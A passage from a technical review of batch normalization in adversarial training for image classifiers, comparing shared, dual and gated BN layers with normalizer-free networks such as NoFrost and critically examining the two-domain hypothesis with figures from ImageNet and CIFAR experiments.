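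The difficulty with shared statistics, if there is one, is that no single mean and variance suit both clean and adversarial activations. Xie and Yuille describe the problem as one of estimation, but the mean and variance of a mixture are no harder to compute than any others. How much sharing them matters depends on how far apart the two groups are. If the adversarial activations had mean 0.1 and variance 1.2, the shared layer would give the clean ones a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.95, and the adversarial ones 0.05 and 1.04. Differences that small would disrupt few later layers. An attack alters every adversarial image, so the two distributions obviously differ somewhat, but the difference inside the network has to be large for the hypothesis to explain a loss of 18 points.

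Xie and Yuille had three pieces of evidence that sharing statistics weakens training on clean and adversarial images. The first came from Xie, Wu and colleagues, who compared the activations of a 50-layer ResNet on clean images and on their adversarial versions. The activations were concentrated on the object in clean images, but also appeared across irrelevant parts of the background in adversarial ones. However, that network had trained only on clean images, and training on both kinds might have reduced the difference. Xie, Wu and colleagues also found the background noise in the activations easy to see but hard to measure.

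Second, several teams had built detectors that distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. But a detector can use any difference between them, so its success doesn't show that the two kinds of image have very different channel means and variances.

The third piece of evidence was more direct. Xie and Yuille trained a network with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images, chose 20 channels at random from one block, and plotted the running statistics from each set of layers. The means and variances clearly differed, and both were larger for adversarial images, which fits the noisy activations. Wang and colleagues later offered a similar plot, using the 15th layer of two 26-layer ResNets, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial images. These networks had different weights throughout, so their channels might not have matched even on identical inputs.

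The results of removing only some of the clean pictures fit the hypothesis less well. With 20% of the clean pictures kept, each batch has five adversarial pictures for every clean one, so the shared statistics should be close to those of adversarial pictures alone. In the invented channel, adversarial activations would come out of BN with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 1.05, close to the ideal 0 and 1. Yet the real network's robust accuracy was still seven points below that of pure adversarial training. Either the real gap between the groups was much larger than in the example, or the clean pictures did harm in some other way.

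### Testing the hypothesis with separate layers

If mixed statistics cause the damage, separating them should restore robustness without removing any clean images from training. Xie and Yuille tested this with dual BN, which uses one set of BN layers for clean images and another for adversarial ones. They took the design from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), who had used it to raise accuracy on clean images in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*.

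At test time nobody knows whether a picture is adversarial, so Xie and Yuille measured each set of BN layers separately. With the adversarial set, the network was 38.3% accurate against a 2,000-step attack, compared with 20.9% for shared BN and 39.2% for pure adversarial training. Its accuracy fell by only half a point between 500 and 2,000 steps. With the clean set, it classified 79.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 78.9% for a network trained on clean pictures alone. That gain of 0.4 points may be real, since three clean training runs by Xie, Wu and colleagues differed by less than 0.1 points, but it rests on one run.

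Adding logit pairing gave 35.3% robust accuracy with the adversarial set and 78.4% clean accuracy with the clean set. Replacing BN with group normalization gave 39.0% in mixed training, although later work with a stronger attack disputes that result.

These effects are large, but the 79.3% and 38.3% accuracies don't belong to the same classifier. With the adversarial set of BN layers, clean accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 78.0% for mixed training with shared BN. Switching from shared BN to the adversarial set therefore raises robust accuracy by 17.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points. Each set of BN layers makes the shared filters behave much like a network trained on only clean or only adversarial images.

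The near tie with pure adversarial training also depends on the strength of the training attack. Xie and Yuille repeated the comparison with weaker training attacks and again tested every network against a 2,000-step attack.

| Attack steps in training | Mixed, shared BN | Mixed, separate BN | Pure adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.9% | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 32.8% | 36.8% |
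| 5 | 0.0% | 31.2% | 35.9% |

With 20 steps or fewer, separate layers recover most of the lost robustness but remain four to five points behind. Mixed training with shared BN collapses. The network trained on five steps kept 41.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack, 17.6% under 20 steps and 0.2% under 100. It has apparently learned to defeat short attacks without becoming robust, which resembles gradient masking. The two-domain hypothesis doesn't readily explain why the collapse depends so strongly on the number of training steps, since the shared layers mix clean and adversarial images in every row of the table.

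In another experiment, Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its BN layers on clean images. Within a few epochs, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead took a network trained on clean images and retrained its BN layers on adversarial ones, its accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 0%. Retraining BN layers can therefore adapt robust filters to clean images, but it can't make ordinary filters robust.

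### Smaller perturbations and stronger attacks

Xie and Yuille reported exceptions, which they attributed to simpler images and smaller perturbations leaving the clean and adversarial domains closer together, so that one network can handle both. On ImageNet with ε = 8, networks with ordinary BN withstood strong attacks after mixed training. Xie and Yuille also cited Kannan and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues for the same result on smaller datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

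Later tests make these exceptions doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' shared-BN network for CIFAR-10, trained at ε = 8/255, did badly under AutoAttack. The one trained at 16/255 did worse, with 29.86% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.48% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) used a limit of only 4/255 and an untargeted attack. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 with shared BN fell almost to zero by the end of training, while with dual BN it stayed above 34%. However, the training attack had only two steps, and Xie and Yuille had seen mixed training do worst with weak training attacks.

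Xie and Yuille tested their networks with attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen class out of 1,000. Such a target often looks nothing like the picture, which makes the attack harder than an untargeted one, where any wrong label counts as success. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that robustness to random targets is a weaker property than robustness to untargeted attacks. The absolute figures, including 39.2% for pure adversarial training, therefore overstate how well these networks would resist untargeted attacks. The failure of mixed training with shared BN is more reliable evidence, because a stronger attack can only lower its score further.

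### Two changes in one experiment

Dual BN uses separate affine parameters, γ and β, for clean and adversarial images, as well as separate statistics. Xie and Yuille attributed the recovery to the separate statistics, but their experiment didn't isolate their effect from that of the parameters.

In the invented channel, separate affine parameters can undo the effect of shared statistics as completely as separate statistics would. Suppose clean and adversarial images share the mean of 0.5 and the standard deviation of 1.66, but each kind has its own γ and β. With γ = 1.66 and β = 0.50, the clean activations leave the layer with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With γ = 0.83 and β = −0.25, the adversarial activations do too. Separate affine parameters can also give the two groups different means and standard deviations, which is impossible if only the statistics are separate, because both groups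 then always leave the layer with mean β and standard deviation γ.

A rival explanation for the original surprising result doesn't involve BN. In criticizing logit pairing, Engstrom and colleagues had noted that a loss on clean images changes the goal of training. Unlike pure adversarial training, mixed training rewards the network for using patterns that help on clean images, even if a small perturbation can reverse them. A network with too little capacity for both tasks might learn the easier one better, and the mixed network's scores of 78.0% and 20.9% fit that explanation.

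Xie and Yuille's results on depth suggest that the networks lacked capacity. In pure adversarial training with running statistics during the last ten epochs, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. In ordinary training, adding layers beyond 200 made little difference.

The success of dual BN rules out the simplest form of this explanation, that clean images are harmful in themselves. Dual BN kept the clean loss at the same weight, and robust accuracy was still within a point of pure adversarial training. The result is still consistent with a conflict between the two tasks, because dual BN gives each task some parameters of its own, which would ease such a conflict.

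The plot of running statistics has the same weakness. Images reach the plotted block after passing through earlier BN layers whose γ and β differ between the two sets, so the same image sent through both sets would produce different activations and therefore different statistics. When Zhang and colleagues removed this effect in a smaller network, most of the gap disappeared. Their experiments and those of Rebuffi and colleagues point mainly to the affine parameters, but later papers still use the original explanation. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) adopts separate BN layers to solve a "mixture distribution problem", and *SOLAR* (2025), a method for training networks of several sizes at once, describes dual BN as a remedy for mismatched distributions.

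## Methods that keep separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images

Dual BN comes from AdvProp, a training method by Xie, Tan and colleagues that uses adversarial images to raise accuracy on clean ones. Most later methods follow AdvProp's training step and differ mainly in which BN layers they use at test time.

### The training step

For each batch of clean images, the method does the following:

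1. Hold the weights fixed and attack the network with PGD, using the adversarial BN layers. This produces one adversarial image for each clean one.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the clean BN layers and compute their loss.
3. Pass the adversarial images through the same filters with the adversarial BN layers and compute their loss.
4. Add the two losses, compute the gradient of the sum, and update all the weights once.

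The attack generates adversarial images using the adversarial BN layers because the images should be hard for the branch that will be trained on them. Each BN layer processes only clean or only adversarial images, so its batch statistics, running statistics and affine parameters depend only on that kind of image. The shared filters receive gradients from both kinds.

The second set of BN layers takes little memory. A 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights per output channel, and a second BN layer adds only two learned parameters and two stored statistics per channel. In the largest network in the main AdvProp experiments, the extra layers added 0.5% to the parameter count. An update with n attack steps takes n + 2 forward and backward passes, one more than pure adversarial training and the same number as mixed training with shared BN.

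### AdvProp and clean accuracy

Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to keep large networks from overfitting by using adversarial images as extra training data, not to defend against attacks. They first tried training on adversarial images and then fine-tuning on clean ones. This raised a large network's accuracy from 84.5% to 84.8%, but left a medium-sized one 0.2 points below ordinary training. Suspecting that fine-tuning overwrote some of what the networks had learned from adversarial images, they then trained on both kinds at once. At test time they discard the BN layers used for adversarial images, leaving a network of the usual size and speed.

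The AdvProp experiments used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging in size from B0 to B7. The training attacks were weak, with perturbation limits from ε = 1 to ε = 4 and at most five steps, whereas Xie and Yuille had used ε = 16 and 30 steps. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, ε = 4 | AdvProp, best ε | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
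| B0 | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0.7 |

The gains for small networks depend on choosing the best of four attack strengths on the same validation images used for the final score, which inflates the result. With ε = 4, the three smallest networks gained nothing. The gains for B5, B6 and B7 are more reliable because they were at least 0.4 points at every strength. The larger B8 improved from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the highest ImageNet accuracy without extra training data.

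How much of AdvProp's gain comes from separating the BN layers also depends on the network. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% in mixed training with shared BN, and separate layers added only 0.1 points, so nearly all of its gain came from the adversarial images. For B0, accuracy was 0.9 points lower with shared BN than with separate BN. ResNets needed separate BN at every size. Shared BN lowered the accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet by 2.0 points compared with ordinary training, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggested that large networks can represent both kinds of image without help from BN, but a 200-layer ResNet still lost 1.4 points with shared BN. They did not explain why EfficientNets and ResNets differ.

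Separate BN layers helped B7 more on difficult images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, its error score fell from 59.4 with ordinary training to 56.0 with shared BN and 52.9 with AdvProp. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, its accuracy rose from 37.7% with ordinary training to 40.4% with shared BN and 44.7% with AdvProp.

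Xie and colleagues also classified clean images with the adversarial BN layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for B7. They took this drop as a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, but it also reflects the layers' different affine parameters.

### Nobody says which images are adversarial

AdvProp can discard one set of BN layers because it aims only at clean accuracy. A classifier that must also be robust has to choose between the sets without knowing whether an image is adversarial.

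One answer is to use both. In their 2022 paper on removing BN, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran each image through the network twice, once with each set of layers, and averaged the two sets of output scores:

z = (1 − w) · z_clean + w · z_adversarial

A 26-layer ResNet was trained on ImageNet with ε = 8, and its robust accuracy was measured under APGD-CE, the untargeted PGD attack in AutoAttack. With w = 0, which uses only the clean branch, the network had 69.7% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Setting w = 0.9, which moves most of the weight to the adversarial branch, raised robust accuracy to 6.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points, to 57.1%, and doubled the computation per prediction.

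The blend was still better than one shared set of BN layers, which gave 52.7% and 5.0%. Mixing the two branches inside every BN layer, or inside a random subset, gave a worse trade-off than averaging the final scores.

### Letting the user set the balance

*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets the operator adjust a network's robustness after training. Adversarial training normally fixes λ, the weight on the adversarial loss, in advance, so trying another value means training another network. Here the network takes λ as an input. During training, each image gets a λ drawn at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, which sets the weights of that image's clean and adversarial losses. Small auxiliary networks turn λ into an extra scale and offset for each channel, which the main network applies after every BN layer. At test time the operator can set λ to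 any value from 0 to 1.

Changing λ could move a single network for SVHN, the house-number dataset, from 94.4% clean accuracy and 62.2% accuracy under seven-step PGD to 97.1% and 37.3%. Each pair of figures comes from one setting, so the results don't depend on using different branches for clean and adversarial images. But the operator still has to choose λ before knowing whether an attack is coming.

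The first version of the method used ordinary BN and failed. As λ went from 1 to 0.1, robust accuracy on SVHN stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% and clean accuracy stayed below 94%, so the λ input had effectively no influence on the network. Dual BN fixed this, though its rule for choosing the branch is unusual. When λ is 0, images pass through the clean BN layers. At every other value, all images pass through the adversarial BN layers, including the clean images that contribute to the loss, so those layers still handle a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

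Wang, Chen and colleagues chose this rule after training separate networks at different fixed values of λ and plotting the running statistics of each network's last BN layer. The statistics for λ = 0 differed from all the others, even those for λ = 0.1, while the rest largely overlapped. They interpreted this as support for the two-domain hypothesis, but the result doesn't fit that hypothesis well. If the kind of image determined the statistics, a network trained on both clean and adversarial images should have statistics between those of a network trained only on clean images and one trained only on adversarial images. Instead, its statistics resembled those of the network trained only on adversarial images. The statistics seem to depend more on whether the network has learned to resist attacks, although these were separate networks, so their channels may not correspond.

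The robustness figures should also be checked against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, because they were measured only with PGD, at 7 and 20 steps, and two other gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues' shared-BN network withstood PGD but not AutoAttack. The intermediate settings here also pass clean and adversarial images through one set of BN layers, so they may have the same weakness.

An extension of the method also lets the operator choose the network's width, so that a phone can run a narrower version. Each width has its own pair of BN layers, so three widths need six sets. *SOLAR* trained up to eight widths at once and also gave each its own output layer. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points and accuracy under seven-step PGD by up to 7.7 points.

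### Letting the network choose

In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) gave each BN layer four branches, one for clean images and one for each of three kinds of attack, and trained the network to choose among them. They wanted robustness to all three kinds at once. Each kind limits a different measure of the perturbation: the sum of the absolute pixel changes (ℓ1), the Euclidean length (ℓ2), or the largest single pixel change (ℓ∞, the limit used elsewhere in this literature).

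During training, the kind of image is known, so each batch goes through its own branch. A small subnetwork at each layer, the gate, learns to predict the kind from the layer's input. At test time the gate gives each branch k a confidence g_k, and the layer outputs the weighted sum

output = Σ g_k · BN_k(x)

Using only the branch with the highest confidence worked about as well. Liu and colleagues report robust accuracies 10 to 20 points higher than those of earlier defenses against several perturbation types, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. Their tests included AutoAttack and several gradient-free attacks.

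The gate solves the selection problem only if an attacker can't fool it. It learns from images that PGD generated with the correct branch in use, but an attacker can search for a perturbation that fools the gate and the classifier together. A convincing test must attack the whole network with the gate active and include attacks designed to send adversarial images to the clean branch.

The argument for four branches extends the two-domain hypothesis to more domains. Liu and colleagues plotted the running statistics of each branch, which differed, and proved that, for a linear classifier, the distributions of the different kinds of image are a nonzero distance apart. But that distance can be tiny, and the proof doesn't show that one set of statistics would work badly for all of them.

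### Separate layers only during training

AR-AT, a 2024 method by Waseda, Chang and Echizen, discards the clean BN layers after training, whereas AdvProp discards the adversarial ones. Every test image goes through the adversarial layers, so AR-AT doesn't have to choose which layers to use or run any image twice, and its clean and robust accuracies come from the same classifier.

The clean layers are useful during training because the method penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of each image and its adversarial version. A simple penalty pulls both representations toward each other, which can make the clean one worse. Waseda and colleagues therefore treat the clean representation as a fixed target and move only the adversarial one, a technique called stop-gradient. They compared shared and separate BN layers, using ε = 8/255 and AutoAttack. Each table cell lists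 clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Data and network | Shared BN | Separate BN in training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.5%, 45.2% | 85.5%, 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.6%, 42.0% | 88.3%, 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 61.6%, 20.2% | 67.0%, 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.8%, 19.8% | 67.9%, 24.5% |

Separate BN layers raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 2.1 to 5.9 points in all four cases. They also raised both without stop-gradient, though the clean gains were smaller. With shared BN, stop-gradient lowered robust accuracy in two of the four cases.

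The complete method adds a small network that predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one, compares representations at several layers, and adjusts the weights of the two classification losses automatically. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 42.4% for pure adversarial training and 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES. With the wider network, TRADES was one point more robust (51.8% compared with 50.8%), but its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower.

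Waseda and colleagues also tested the clean BN layers that the method normally discards. Switching to them raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%. The convolutional filters were unchanged, so the loss of robustness came from the BN statistics and affine parameters together. The method depends on splitting BN layers, and they leave open whether it could work with layer normalization, which transformers use.

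### Other uses of extra branches

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) aims to make networks robust to natural corruptions such as blur and snow. It makes several copies of an image, each altered at random by changes such as rotation, and searches for the blend of them that raises the network's loss most. The search changes only the blending weights, not individual pixels. Because the resulting images vary so much, each normalization layer sends half of its channels through instance normalization and the other half through dual BN.

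On CIFAR-10-C, a 40-layer WideResNet reached 90.7% accuracy with this layer and 89.6% with dual BN alone. With AugMix, an older method that blends the copies at random, accuracy was 89.0% with ordinary BN and 89.1% with dual BN. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix was half a percentage point less accurate with dual BN than with ordinary BN. The comparison doesn't include an AugMax network with a single ordinary BN, so we can't tell from it how much dual BN contributes to AugMax.

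Contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give different versions of the same picture similar representations, has also adopted separate BN layers. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) found that using one BN for both clean and adversarial images harmed this training, so it used two. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) also used two, with a different momentum for each, which controls how quickly the running statistics follow new batches. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) used three, again on the grounds that BN matters when clean and adversarial data are mixed.

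### Statistics or parameters as the justification

Most of these methods justify separate layers by the difference between clean and adversarial statistics. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues challenged that explanation and proposed the two-task hypothesis, that clean accuracy and robustness each need some separate parameters. Later uses of separate layers have not adopted this hypothesis. Like *SOLAR*, *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) appeals to mismatched distributions, though it applies the idea outside adversarial training. Tareen and Yuan trained one 34-layer ResNet on five image datasets, with separate BN layers and a separate output layer for each. The network took 87 MB, compared with 428 MB for five separate networks, and its average accuracy was slightly higher. Choosing the right layers is easy here because the user knows which dataset an image belongs to. The paper's plots show different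 running statistics for the five datasets, but each dataset also has its own γ and β, so the statistics alone may not explain the accuracy.

An earlier paper, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), does argue from the parameters, though it uses separate BN layers for lightly and heavily altered training images rather than for clean and adversarial ones. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the means and variances of the two sets were fairly similar in most layers, while the affine parameters γ and β differed substantially, especially in the early layers. The paper concludes that separate parameters let the network compute a different function for each kind of image, which offsets the differences in their low-level statistics. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024), which reuses AugMax's layer for another kind of altered image,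 also found that the affine parameters differed most in the early layers, but attributed this to the difference in distributions. Measurements on trained networks can't show whether separate parameters are necessary, because parameters that are free to differ usually will, even if the network doesn't need them to.

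## The case for removing normalization

Dual BN adds a second set of BN layers, which requires choosing between the two sets at test time. Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained on clean and adversarial images with no BN at all. If mixed training fails because the two kinds of image share one mean and variance, a network that never computes a mean or variance should avoid the problem. It also gives a single prediction for each image, so its clean and robust accuracies are measured on the same classifier.

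For years, removing normalization was impractical because very deep residual networks trained badly or not at all without it. The networks that train well without it use several substitutes for BN, any of which might also affect robustness.

### Why residual networks needed BN

A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input x through a short stack of convolutions, the residual branch f, and adds the result to the input, which arrives unchanged along a skip connection:

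output = x + f(x)

With the usual random starting weights, the residual branch's output has about the same variance as its input. The two are uncorrelated, so adding them doubles the variance, and 50 blocks multiply it by about 10¹⁵. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) proved that this growth also makes gradients explode. In certain layers, the gradient is at least as large as the loss minus a bounded term, all divided by the size of the layer's weights. Very large outputs produce a very large loss, which raises this lower bound on the gradient.

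De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explained how BN keeps the variance from doubling at each residual block. A BN layer at the start of the residual branch resets the variance there to 1, so each block adds only about 1 to the total. The variance entering block ℓ is then about ℓ, and the branch supplies only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance leaving the block, or about 2% at the 50th block. Most blocks in a deep network therefore initially output something close to their input, and gradients flow back along the skip connections almost unchanged.

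The theory that Galloway and colleagues cited against BN covers only networks without skip connections. In residual networks, which are much more common, BN keeps the gradients under control at the start of training.

### Fixup and SkipInit

If BN helps mainly by starting each block near the identity, other methods can do the same with less computation. De and Smith's method, SkipInit, multiplies each branch's output by one learned number that starts at 0. Each block therefore initially outputs an exact copy of its input, and the branches' contribution grows gradually during training. De and Smith tested it on CIFAR-10 with WideResNets of three depths.

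| Treatment | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, starting at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| SkipInit, starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No BN, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

Dividing by √2 cancels the doubling and stops the activations from exploding, but the deepest network still failed to train. Keeping the signal at a constant size is evidently not enough. The branches also have to start out small compared with the skip connections.

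Fixup achieves this mainly through the initial weights. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma observed that a training step changes all L branches at once and that these changes push the network's output in nearly the same direction. Each branch should therefore contribute only about 1/L of the intended change. Their method has three rules:

1. Set the last layer of every branch, and the final classification layer, to 0.
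2. Multiply the initial weights of the other layers in each branch by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where m is the number of layers in the branch.
3. Give each branch one learned multiplier, and add one learned offset before each convolution, linear layer and activation function.

In a network with 100 two-layer branches, the second rule makes the first layer's weights ten times smaller. That rule alone was enough to train extremely deep networks, and the other two raised their performance to that of normalized networks. On CIFAR-10, Fixup matched BN's accuracy after one epoch at depths of up to 10,000 layers.

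Galloway and colleagues had used Fixup for the WideResNet that resisted PGD better than its counterpart with BN. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) also found that ordinarily trained networks with Fixup and other replacements for BN were more accurate under attack, though less accurate on clean images. Neither group trained on adversarial images in these tests, so BN never had to normalize a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Removing BN can apparently help for reasons unrelated to the two-domain hypothesis.

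### Scaled weight standardization

Fixup and SkipInit still fell short of BN on ImageNet. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, traced part of the difficulty to what they call mean shift. ReLU never outputs a negative number, and for Gaussian inputs its average output is about 0.4. A filter that takes a weighted sum of such values has an average output of about 0.4 times the sum of its weights. Random weights almost never sum to zero, so each channel picks up an offset that is the same for every image. The offsets grow with depth until they exceed the differences between images.

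BN subtracts this offset after it appears. Scaled weight standardization prevents it from appearing, by replacing each filter's weights W with

Ŵ = (W − μ) / (σ√N)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's weights, and N is the fan-in, the number of inputs that the filter adds together. A 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels has N = 2,304. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) defines N as the fan-in, but Wang and colleagues mistakenly call it the batch size when they reproduce the formula. Using the batch size would make the weights depend on the number of images in a batch.

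Suppose a filter has four weights, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2, their standard deviation is 1 and √N is 2, so the standardized weights are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If each of the four inputs has an offset of 0.4, the original filter outputs an offset of 3.2 and the standardized one outputs 0. The squares of the standardized weights sum to 1 whatever the scale of the original weights. A fixed gain, 1.71 for ReLU networks, makes up for the variance that the activation function removes.

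Brock, De and Smith combined this with blocks of the form

output = x + α · f(x/β)

where α is a small constant, usually 0.2, and β is the standard deviation that x should have at initialization. Simple arithmetic gives β without any data. The variance starts at 1 and rises by α² = 0.04 per block, so after five blocks it is 1.2 and β is about 1.10. BN would measure this quantity from the batch. The resulting networks, NF-ResNets, also use SkipInit's learned multipliers.

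Removing BN also removes the noise in the batch statistics, and that noise discourages overfitting. Brock, De and Smith replaced it with dropout, which randomly switches off activations, and stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks with 288 layers.

| Network | Without dropout and stochastic depth | With both |
|---|---|---|
| BN | 78.8% | 79.5% |
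| NF-ResNet | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| SkipInit | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| Fixup | 76.2% | 78.4% |

NF-ResNets match networks with BN only with the added regularization. Without it, two of the five training runs collapsed, and the 78.1% figure excludes them. NF-ResNets do much better than networks with BN when batches are small. After 15 epochs of training on batches of four images, a 50-layer NF-ResNet reached 69.9%, compared with 55.7% for a 50-layer network with BN.

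### Adaptive gradient clipping

With batches of 4,096 images or more, NF-ResNets did worse than networks with BN. Large batches need large learning rates, and unnormalized networks became unstable at those rates. Brock, De and colleagues solved this with adaptive gradient clipping, which shortens a filter's gradient whenever it exceeds a set fraction of the length of the filter's weight vector. This prevents any single step from changing a filter by a large fraction of its size. If the threshold is 0.01, for example, a filter of length 2 can have a gradient no longer than 0.02.

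Ordinary clipping, which limits the length of the whole network's gradient, also allowed larger batches, but its threshold needed careful retuning whenever the depth, batch size or learning rate changed. The adaptive version trained stably with batches of up to 4,096, though it helped less with small ones. A redesigned architecture trained with it reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, one point above AdvProp's best EfficientNet. By 2021, then, networks could drop BN without losing clean accuracy.

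Whether these networks are free of normalization is debatable. Hoedt, Hochreiter and Klambauer (2022), in *Normalization is Dead, Long Live Normalization!*, point out that NF-ResNets imitate BN. Dividing by β replaces dividing by the batch's standard deviation, centering the weights replaces subtracting the mean, and dropout replaces the batch noise. They conclude that the design swaps one kind of normalization for another, applied to weights instead of activations. This distinction is very important for the two-domain hypothesis, because the weights are the same for clean and adversarial images, and an NF-ResNet has no activation statistics for the two kinds of image to share.

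Hoedt and colleagues also note that the scaling scheme suits only networks with additive skip connections. Zhu and colleagues later took a simpler approach for transformers in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), replacing layer normalization with tanh(αx), where α is learned. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaced tanh with the error function, a similar S-shaped curve, which outperformed layer normalization on image recognition, image generation, speech and DNA sequences. Both papers base their case on accuracy and ease of training, not on resistance to attack.

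### NoFrost on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues combined NF-ResNets with mixed adversarial training and called the method NoFrost, for normalizer-free robust training. They trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses (λ = 0.5) and a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. The table compares NoFrost with a ResNet-50 that used ordinary shared BN and the same loss.

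| Test | Shared BN | NoFrost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.28% | 74.06% | 14.78 |
| PGD | 13.57% | 22.45% | 8.88 |
| APGD-CE | 7.80% | 11.96% | 4.16 |
| AutoAttack, fast version | 6.23% | 9.36% | 3.13 |

Wang and colleagues give NoFrost's accuracy under PGD as 23.56% in the abstract and 22.45% in the results. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with BN.

The gain in clean accuracy is the most reliable result because a stronger attack can't change it. NoFrost's clean accuracy was 2.00 points below that of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, while the network with BN was 16.78 points below. Averaging the two branches of dual BN had reduced a smaller network's clean accuracy by far more than NoFrost did, and had yielded less robustness.

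However, the network with BN failed differently here than in Xie and Yuille's experiments. Their network stayed accurate on clean images but lost most of its robustness to long attacks, while Wang and colleagues' network had clean accuracy closer to what Xie and Yuille got from pure adversarial training. The two experiments used different depths, limits and kinds of attack, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, if sharing statistics damages clean accuracy in one experiment and robustness in the other, it is harder to be confident that the same mechanism is at work in both.

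Wang and colleagues also trained a version called NoFrost\*, with other altered images added to the training data, including ones designed to stop networks relying on texture. They report that this made the network robust to attacks and to several kinds of natural change in the images.

### How much robustness survives stronger attacks

NoFrost's lead over BN shrinks from 8.88 points under PGD to 3.13 under the fast AutoAttack. The relative lead holds up fairly well, with NoFrost's accuracy going from about 1.65 times BN's to 1.5 times. AutoAttack found adversarial versions of at least 58% of the images that NoFrost classified correctly under PGD, compared with at least 54% for the network with BN. PGD exaggerated the robustness of both networks by a similar factor, so the large gap between the two attacks isn't limited to networks without BN.

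Most of NoFrost's drop, 10.5 of 13.1 points, occurs between PGD and APGD-CE. Both attacks normally maximize the same cross-entropy loss, but APGD-CE adjusts its step size during the attack. The most likely reason for the drop is that PGD took too few steps or badly chosen ones. A flat loss is a less likely explanation because it would have hampered APGD-CE too. Xie and Yuille saw the same pattern in mixed training, where robust accuracy kept falling as they lengthened the attack.

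Even 9.36% may be too high, because the fast version of AutoAttack omits two of the four attacks, including the gradient-free one. If removing BN made the network's gradients less informative, both PGD variants would overestimate NoFrost's robustness more than the BN network's, which could matter because NoFrost's lead is only three points.

Rebuffi and colleagues raised an objection of this kind in 2022. They wrote that removing BN preserves clean accuracy but "negatively affects the robustness against stronger attacks". They support this by citing an issue in NoFrost's public code repository, not an experiment of their own. No independent re-evaluation of the NoFrost models, and no reply from Wang and colleagues, appears to have been published.

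The objection also leaves open what NoFrost is less robust than. Wang and colleagues' figures contradict the objection if the comparison is with shared BN and the same loss, unless the two missing attacks would reverse the order. The objection is much more plausible if the comparison is with pure adversarial training. Mixed training with shared BN did so badly against Xie and Yuille's long attacks that a method can beat it by a wide margin and still be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants robustness.

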